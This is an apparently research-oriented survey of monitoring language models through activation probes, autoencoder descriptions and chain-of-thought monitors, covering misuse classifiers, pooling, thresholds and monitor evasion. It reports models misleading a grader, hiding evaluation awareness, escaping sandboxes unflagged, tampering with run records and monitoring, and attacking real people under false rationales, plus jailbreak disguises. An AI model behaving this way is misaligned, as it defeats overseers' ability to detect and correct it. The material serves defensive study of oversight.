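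Goodfire argues that using a second language model to judge every run is slow and prohibitively expensive. It cites a recent Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, those transcripts total almost a trillion tokens, which a judge would have to process again and a probe would not.

Probes are also much more practical in training runs than in a public service because of the high rate of cheating in training. Suppose a probe catches 80% of runs that contain a hack and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs contain a hack, 94% of its alarms are correct. If only one run in 10,000 contains a hack, fewer than 0.2% of its alarms are correct. Goodfire proposes using the alarms to pause runs and to find broken tasks that reward cheating. Mistakes matter less for these uses than for accusing a deployed model.

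*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses a related method that reads several layers. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. It then records residual-stream activations from both copies as they write, converts them into sparse features, and combines the results into an estimate for the whole answer. Using two copies provides plenty of examples of each kind, but a classifier might learn to recognise the second copy by some other effect of its fine-tuning.

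### Turning activations into text and back

All these probes need someone to choose the property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version ĥ:

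L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The quality measure compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The Anthropic researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of text, which typically gave a fraction of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

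This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. In practice, the descriptions stayed readable but often invented details. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

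The descriptions can still reveal what a model doesn't say. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of code shortcut, after being told not to, and added a variable to its script declaring that it had used none. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model never mentioned this in its output. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned that it might be being tested.

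A common objection is that a verbaliser may just reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 model organisms trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, even though the researchers had trained the verbalisers on the original models, not on these organisms. Copying can't explain this result, since the word appears nowhere in the text, but a verbaliser that recovered enough hints could still have inferred the word from them.

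In July 2026, two researchers compared these descriptions with other ways of finding cases where a monitor noticed reward hacking but failed to report it in its verdict. They used open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters as monitors and gave them transcripts from stronger agents, some of which had cheated. The descriptions came from the monitor's activations, not the agent's.

Descriptions taken at eight evenly spaced points in the transcript improved on the monitor's verdict in only one of three datasets. They mostly recorded the kind of text the monitor was reading, so an honest run and a cheating run of the same task could look almost identical. The descriptions were generally more useful when the researchers asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and took them at the token where it answered.

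Even then, a classifier reading the monitor's chain of thought recovered more of the missed cheating than one reading the descriptions, and a probe on the activation the descriptions were written from did best overall. The probe's advantage over the descriptions is expected, because by the data-processing inequality, a description written from an activation can't contain more information about cheating than the activation does. The chain of thought can contain more, because the monitor can look back at the transcript and do further reasoning as it writes. The descriptions caught some cases that the chain of thought missed, which is a reason to use both when compute is available.

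A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe could score every token and choose a few for the verbaliser to describe.

### Where the signal was readable

These studies do not show that dishonesty passes through a narrow point between layers. In the sleeper agent, the signal became prominent in the middle of the model and faded gradually through the remaining layers, so a probe would have worked at many of them. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers, types of classifier and other settings, and kept what worked best on prompted lies.

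Searching many layers for the best probe can make a useless probe look good. With 50 lies and 50 honest answers, a probe that has learned nothing has an AUROC that typically varies by about 0.06 around 0.5, and the best of 60 independent probes would reach about 0.63 by luck. The real effect would be smaller because probes on neighbouring layers are too similar to count as independent. With the 3,000 tuning examples that Cooney and colleagues used, it would be negligible. The larger risk in their case is that the best layer for detecting prompted lies may be the wrong one for trained lies.

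Apollo's researchers noted that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter recall. This seems to conflict with the evidence that neighbouring layers carry similar information. Perhaps the ranking of cases stays much the same while the scores shift relative to the threshold, as apparently happened with the trained lies.

The clearest evidence that depth matters comes from Anthropic's autoencoders, applied to the model organism that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score responses. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned these scoring systems. One trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the motive for exploiting them. A monitor at the later point could have detected what the model was about to do without revealing why. This is only one organism,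 but the result suggests that motives may be easiest to detect at an earlier point than actions.

Cooney and colleagues suggest probes that read several layers at once, which is almost the opposite of monitoring one handoff. The best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 even after heavy tuning.

The choice of token also supports monitoring handoffs. The sleeper-agent probe read the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its response. The descriptions that exposed the hidden motive appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. In both the AISI and the July studies, reading the answer to a follow-up question worked better than the alternatives on at least some difficult cases. Asking a question may create a useful handoff because the model has to combine the relevant information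 at the token where it answers. However, the question requires an extra run and reveals to the model what the monitor is meant to detect.

Most of this evidence shows what information a probe can read, but not whether the model uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to a causal test by asking Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt had promised a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the description of a single token at the end of the line about the reward and changed "reward" to "penalty". They rebuilt the activation from the edited text and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The information at that position had therefore influenced the choice, although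 the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

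## Probes for harmful requests and dangerous conduct

Researchers can usually tell from a request's text whether it seeks help with a biological weapon, so they can label it without knowing what a model believes. Probes for misuse therefore avoid most of the labelling problems that affect deception probes, and they have come much closer to everyday use. Their record is the best evidence so far on how well activation monitoring works at scale and which layers and positions to read.

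### Reusing the model's own computation

Using a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes cheaper classifiers built from activations that the main model already computes. The team trained these classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test prompts included about 2,500 that attackers had used to get harmful responses from Claude 3.5 models.

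A linear probe on the average activation of the whole prompt performed worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. A probe that used a moving average of its scores performed better than a separate classifier using 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one using 9%. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It performed about as well as a separate classifier using 25% as much compute as the main model, while using an assumed 4% or so. The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its architecture confidential.

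*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, from the same year, applied the idea more broadly, to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, as medical or financial advice can. The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and mental health posts. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

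The estimated reduction in computation of six orders of magnitude comes from counting operations. The best probe multiplies each activation, a vector of 8,192 numbers, by two learned vectors, which the researchers count as 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, which is about 980,000 times as many. Only a developer who already runs the monitored model and can access its internals can get this reduction.

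### Two production systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token while the model writes its response. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

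z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate.

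The system added 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. People recruited by Anthropic to attack it spent about 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got around the safeguards on all eight target questions (a universal jailbreak).

Google DeepMind's work covers cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble the questions that security staff ask. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Their error rates come from test sets:

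| Test set | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

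The probe is competitive on most of these tests and costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run, but it does much worse on attacks disguised as stories. Its false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test. A security company could not rely on the 0.7% rate for ordinary coding, because its staff ask the second kind of question all day.

### Which layer to read

Most of the single-layer probes in these studies read from the middle of the model or somewhat later. The exact layer seems to matter little. In the high-stakes study, accuracy on the training data rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. In early experiments at Anthropic, probe quality stayed high up to the final layer.

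Probes may work better when they read more of a model's layers. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around Claude's safeguards. The probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers always did worse. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. Their multi-layer probe matched or only slightly outperformed single-layer ones, though with it they didn't have to search for the best layer.

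The two studies used different models and tests, so their results do not directly conflict. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a disguise can weaken the signal at one depth but not at another. Extra layers would then be more useful against deliberate attacks.

### Which positions to read

A probe can score every token in a prompt, and a monitor has to combine these scores into one decision, a step called pooling. It might take the score of the last token, the average, or the maximum. The moving-average method from Anthropic's 2025 work is a compromise. It updates a running value at each token,

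EMA_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·EMA_(t−1)

and uses the highest value that the average reaches. Suppose harmless tokens score 0.02 and harmful ones 0.98. A single stray token at 0.98 raises the moving average to 0.5, but four in a row raise it to 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, only the run of four triggers an alarm.

How a monitor combines token scores matters most for long prompts. If a 200-token harmful request is hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, it raises the plain average only from 0.02 to about 0.0202. Using the maximum can instead cause false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores highly, a prompt of that length will contain about nine such tokens, and the monitor will flag almost every prompt that long.

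Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines positions | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, then its highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
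| Highest value for each of several learned patterns | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Weighted average within 10-token windows, then the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A version of the fourth method with 20 learned patterns flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. This is partly because the researchers set the threshold using short prompts, and the maximum tends to rise with prompt length. Training the weighted average on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources.

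Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried to predict from a reasoning model's prompt and chain of thought whether its final response would be harmful. In an abstract presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they reported that average pooling and last-token reading fell to near-random performance, while maximum pooling reached an AUROC of up to 95%. That result was widely noticed, but it changed in a later version of the paper, which covers seven models and reports average AUROCs of 92.5% for maximum pooling, 91.3% for average pooling and 72.0% for the last token. The new figures largely remove the case against average pooling for this task, but last-token reading was still worse in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its score moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on where the text stopped.

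*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how a monitor at one position can miss a signal present elsewhere. Doda trained probes on the last token of the prompt in three open models. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 64–87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which add role-play or other misleading text. In all 279 missed cases where Doda could locate the original request within the prompt, the same probe gave a high score at the request's own tokens.

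Taking the maximum probe score over all tokens caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Doda had trained the probe only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens were unreliable, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues included the pooling step in training. A model of how activations change over the user's text caught 97–98% of jailbreaks and flagged only 6–15% of the XSTest prompts.

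Reading the last token can work when the text is complete. In the matched comparison by Guan and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.972 on finished responses. On unfinished responses, it caught 62% of harmful ones and flagged 14.5% of safe ones. A rolling average caught 91% of harmful ones and flagged 1.7% of safe ones.

As with deception probes, adding a question can make the last position more informative. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues added a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information, then probed the final token. This probe did about as well as the moving-average probe, but it delayed the response and its assumed compute overhead was 3% instead of 0.1%.

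These results support fixing a monitor at one layer much more than fixing it at one position. The cut between two bands of layers includes the residual streams at all positions, and a harmful request can be easy to detect at one position but hard to detect at the last. Reading every position is also practical, since a probe takes almost no compute per token.

### False alarms and a second check

When harmful requests are rare, most of a good probe's alarms are false, as with the toy monitor in the first section. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests in a million and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for each true one.

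Suppose a monitor that uses more compute examines only the 10,089 flagged requests. It catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Set-up | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Probe, then a second check | 81 | 100 | 1.2 |
| The same, but the second check wrongly flags 20% of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 25 |

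As the last row shows, the second monitor receives an unusual sample. Harmless requests that the probe wrongly flagged are often the ones another monitor is most likely to flag wrongly too. However, two of these studies support the earlier finding that probes and text monitors make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than their probe and a text classifier did. In the high-stakes study, combining a probe with a language-model monitor often worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two.

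The second check adds little to the cost because it runs so rarely. Anthropic's 2025 study uses the formula

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. With a probe costing 0.1% of the main model, a second monitor as expensive as the main model, and f = 1%, the total is 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%.

The second check cannot recover anything the probe misses, so overall recall in the example falls from 90% to 81%. Developers can compensate by lowering the probe's threshold, as Anthropic did when it sent 5.5% of traffic to its second classifier. Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds. They accept the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and send the prompt to Gemini only when the score falls in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash this way produced fewer errors than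 either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

A second check doesn't eliminate false alarms. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% would mean 500 flags per million queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those flags could be correct, so there would be at least four false alarms for each correct flag.

### Catching what the model already refuses

A monitor adds the most protection on harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how often monitors catch those requests. The study worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. Given eight tries at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once and 340 of the indirect ones.

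The monitors were weakest on the requests the model answered. At a 1% false positive rate, two probes caught 67% and 71% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 21% and 22% of those it answered. Both probes had AUROCs above 0.9 on the indirect requests, so the problem was not visible in the usual summary score. Four text monitors showed the same pattern, though most showed it less strongly. With the overall false positive rate kept at 1%, the study's seven main monitors combined missed more requests than the best single monitor.

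Karne attributes this to explicit wording. As the wording became softer, the target model's internal measure of harmfulness fell, even though the intent had not changed. A probe that relies on this measure will tend to miss the same requests as the model. This seriously limits what monitors can learn from internal handoffs, because the model may never compute the judgement that the monitor is meant to read.

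The high-stakes probe showed a similar weakness. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that probes with thresholds set on other data blocked most harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

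Training can correct some of this. Karne retrained a text monitor on all three wordings of the harmful requests. Recall on the indirect requests the model answered rose from 24% to 98%, but the monitor also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. When the training data also included harmless requests in all three wordings, recall was 89% and that false positive rate fell to 1.1%. When the added requests were instead harmless ones that looked harmful, recall fell to 4% in one version, apparently because the monitor learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. The study did not retrain any probes, so it is unclear whether this kind of training would work for them.

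Another reply is that the study's monitors read only the request. Anthropic's system also reads the response, which may be more explicit than the request when it is harmful. In its tests, Anthropic graded what the model wrote and filtered out refusals, which is closer to the measure Karne recommends. The second check described above can also clear harmless requests that a probe flags because of their wording.

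### From good scores to useful alarms

Monitoring agents is harder because one task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check and a task involves 10 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that researchers should therefore measure false alarms per task and use that rate to set thresholds.

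Gao's main example uses AgentDojo, a test in which an agent's tool results contain malicious instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts by a Qwen2.5-7B agent, and a probe read the model's activations just before the agent's next step. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instructions at least once, and a last-token probe caught two. At thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, the last-token probe and a version that also used the text had false alarm rates of 19–20%.

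Setting a reliable threshold can also take dozens of harmless tasks. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. If the true false alarm rate at that threshold were 5%, the chance of seeing no higher score in the sample would be 0.95^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. Gao's test with a browser agent had 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold with the required confidence.

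Gao does not conclude that activation monitors generally fail. The AgentDojo test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than planned, and counting ten attempts as one case makes false alarms more likely than in a single run. In two other tests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% setting, from 38% to 64% for high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a model would refuse a request.

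Thresholds can also fail without repeated checks. When Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, their probes' rates on test data were 2.5–6.8%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to a model changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely moved. A developer who checked only AUROC after an update would miss most of these failures. The study proposes estimating the new rate from a sample of harmless cases, which would show when the threshold needs resetting.

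Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) give the strongest reply on agents in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe monitors the company's 501-billion-parameter Beam model for help with cyberattacks. It keeps a small memory that it updates at every token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a long task. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agent transcripts, where each chunk contains one request, action or explanation. These labels let the probe learn to raise its score for a harmful request and lower it again if the model refuses.

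The probe's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, which accounts for the many checks within each one. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using Kimi K3. A language model assigned the training labels, so the probe may have learned that model's judgement, including any mistakes. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

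The harmless validation transcripts were deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rate on ordinary work may be lower than 5%. But at 5%, a service that stopped an agent at every alarm would interrupt one harmless task in 20. A second check could reduce interruptions if it finished before the agent took its next action.

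## Whether models can evade a monitor placed at a handoff

Monitors for misuse have to handle people who disguise their requests, but usually not a model that hides its own misconduct, as a misaligned model might. A monitor at a handoff can miss a model's misconduct because the computation behind it never passes through that point, or passes through in a form the monitor wasn't trained on. The model may also deliberately shape what appears there, or training may have rewarded it for not setting off alarms. Only deliberate shaping requires the model to intend to hide something, so a monitor can fail even when the model isn't trying to evade it.

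AISI published two reports on these problems in 2026. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December) reports results from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. It finds that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than its authors had expected.

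### Computation that never reaches the monitor

In one of the December tests, AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems solved by any model AISI had tested before would take the same student about 6 minutes.

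A monitor reading Astra's text would have seen almost none of this work. The test shows what Astra can do when it answers directly, but not how much it leaves out when it is free to write. Mathematics is also a favourable case for unwritten reasoning, because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. An agent trying to sabotage a project has to open files and react to what it finds, so at least some of its steps will show up as actions.

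Internal monitors can miss computation in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of line lengths without any numbers appearing in its workspace, even though nobody had asked it to keep them out. The count must still have been somewhere in the activations, so a monitor that reads only a small part of the activations is easier to bypass than one that reads all of them.

New architectures could open further gaps. If Astra is a looped transformer, as a press report cited by draganover claims, a probe at one layer would have to read every pass through that layer. A probe trained on the first pass might not recognise what the layer holds on later passes. The May report also considers systems that store memories as vectors instead of text. Anyone can read the text at that handoff today, but checking the vectors would require internal monitors.

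### Signals in an unfamiliar form

The probes that missed the French backdoor in Gaperon-8B had learned to recognise ordinary French rather than an upcoming change of language. The Apollo probe fell to near chance on lies that researchers had trained models to tell. Developers or researchers had trained both behaviours deliberately, but not to evade a probe.

Ordinary training could create the same mismatch by accident. In a forum post about the May report, its first author, Taylor, calls for research on whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning ("representational drift") and whether that change makes internal monitors harder to train afterwards. Researchers still need to measure this risk, and drift is not yet a documented failure.

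Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for honest answers and 3 for lies. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers and catches 75% of lies. If training rotates the direction that encodes lying by 60 degrees and changes nothing else, the average score for lies would fall to 3 × cos 60° = 1.5, and the probe would catch only 20% of them. AUROC would fall much less, from 0.98 to 0.86.

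The experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people do not have, and about how much this would matter. How much it matters probably depends on the monitoring tool. The Jacobian lens can only return words, so it would have no good way to report such a concept. A probe might still work, because it needs labels for what the model did, not a name for each concept the model used.

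The May report also describes a model that continues to update its weights between sessions, which would make drift harder to manage. Developers currently need to recheck a probe when they release a new version of the model. With continual updates, they would have to keep rechecking it while the model was in use.

In Taylor's personal view, investigators can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it, for example with internal methods. Faults that a model is not aware of, such as isolated backdoors, are usually much harder to find. This helps to explain the French backdoor, since a probe for guilty intentions has little to detect if a trigger just switches the model to another behaviour.

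### Deliberate control of what appears

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

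Long reasoning helps a monitor because a single slip may be enough to give the model away. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of revealing the forbidden content in every 1,000 words, independently of the rest. It will write 1,000 words without a slip 95% of the time, but 30,000 words only 21% of the time.

In another test, AISI told models to try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Phoenix reports these results for the weakest sandbox:

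| Model | Attempts that escaped without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | under 15% |
| "DERWENT", the newest model tested, whose developer AISI does not name | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, a pre-release version without safeguards | 45% |

The figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, so the instruction led to an unnoticed escape in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better guide to a model that has decided to escape for its own reasons, since such a model would not refuse.

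The newer models may have done better in this test because they were more skilled, not because they were trying harder to hide. A skilled model may escape with two commands where a weaker one tries twenty, which leaves the monitor less to notice. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An agent's actions, like its written reasoning, are therefore easier to monitor when the task forces the agent to produce a lot of them.

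Models also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after researchers told them about a monitor. The OpenAI result comes closest to showing a model shaping a written handoff without being told to, but the agents may have had another reason to be brief.

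According to Phoenix, some OpenAI agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described Astra as "better at avoiding monitoring", which could mean either silent reasoning or active interference. Better probes would help with silent reasoning, while interference calls for ordinary security that keeps the monitor and its logs out of the agent's reach.

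Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nobody has asked the model to conceal anything. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through the software they used. In simulated reruns, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

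A monitor reading that reasoning would find an innocent explanation for the attack. The model may have been hiding its view of the situation, or it may have persuaded itself, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which. When asked directly, the model gave an answer that its reasoning had left out, which is another reason to add a question before reading a model's activations or text.

Most evidence on whether models can deliberately control their internal workspace comes from tests that instruct them to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fill its workspace with concepts of citrus fruits when asked, but it usually failed to keep out a concept it was told to avoid. This suggests that models have less control over their workspace than over their text. However, the model was not trained for this task, and practice might improve its control.

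### Training that rewards going unflagged

Training can teach a model to evade a monitor even if the model never plans to. Suppose 100 training runs pass their tests. Thirty solved the task honestly, 50 cheated and set off the monitor, and 20 cheated unnoticed. If the developer removes the 50 flagged runs and trains on the rest, the share of cheating in the training data falls from 70% to 40%, but the only examples of cheating the model learns from are ones the monitor missed.

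Developers can select for misconduct that the monitor misses even if they don't use the monitor in training, for example by training ten versions of a model and releasing the one that triggers the fewest alarms.

When Google trained a model directly on its written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention roughly tripled. Models trained against a monitor of their internal activations have also learned to evade it.

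The obvious precaution is to keep the monitor out of the training reward. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers hold out their most informative and fragile sources of evidence from training and use them as independent checks. The sources used in training should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those held out. Training against one probe and holding out another at the next layer would probably not meet this condition, because neighbouring layers carry such similar information.

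Google's comparison run, in which training had no access to the reasoning, supports this advice. The advice is hard to follow because a developer who sees an alarm will want to act on it. Using alarms to find and repair broken tasks, as Goodfire suggests, is safer than discarding the flagged runs. In the example above, closing the loophole would make all 70 cheats fail, including the 20 that the monitor missed.

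### Reading several points and retraining

A model that bypasses one handoff may still be visible at another. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the May report, lists four places to look: internal activations, chains of thought, external actions and messages between agents. A monitor at each place adds less if it misses the same cases as the others.

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of misconduct. If their misses are independent, only 4% of cases will get past both. But if 15% of cases leave no trace that either can recognise, about 15% will get past both, and a third monitor with the same blind spot will hardly help. Karne found that probes and text monitors were both weakest on indirectly worded requests, which suggests their misses may overlap. Taylor names shared failures between monitoring methods as a research priority.

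A developer can correct drift by retraining the monitor on new cases, if it has any. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are probably the most useful for detecting drift, because recorded incidents come from earlier models. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the most important cases for retraining, which are examples of misconduct that every existing monitor has missed.

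### Training models to be easier to read

Another reply is to change the model instead of the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, rewards a model for writing reasoning that helps to predict its output. For each prompt x, the researchers sample n chains of thought z₁, …, z_n, each with its own output o. They then compare how likely an output is given its own reasoning with how likely it is on average across all the sampled reasoning:

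r_i = (1/length of o_i) × [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) × Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given three other samples. The average is 0.3, so the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely whatever the reasoning, the bracket would be zero, because the reasoning would add nothing to what the prompt already reveals.

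The method caps the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model if its outputs after a given chain of thought differ too much from the original model's. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by giving old phrases new private meanings. The procedure uses neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for misconduct, so it does not give the model a particular monitor to avoid.

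In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. A judge model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how complete and readable it was, and the average score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Then training the model for monitorability recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

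A harder test used a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to conceal faulty programs from a monitor reading its chain of thought. The researchers used hidden tests to identify the programs that cheated:

| Version of the model | Cheating caught | Honest work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the penalty on changed meanings | 54.5% | 20.1% |
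| Rewarded only for longer reasoning | 3.9% | not stated here |

The version rewarded only for length wrote chains of thought roughly as long as those from the full method, so longer text accounts for little of the improvement. The monitor still missed more than six in ten cheats, but it had previously missed almost all of them.

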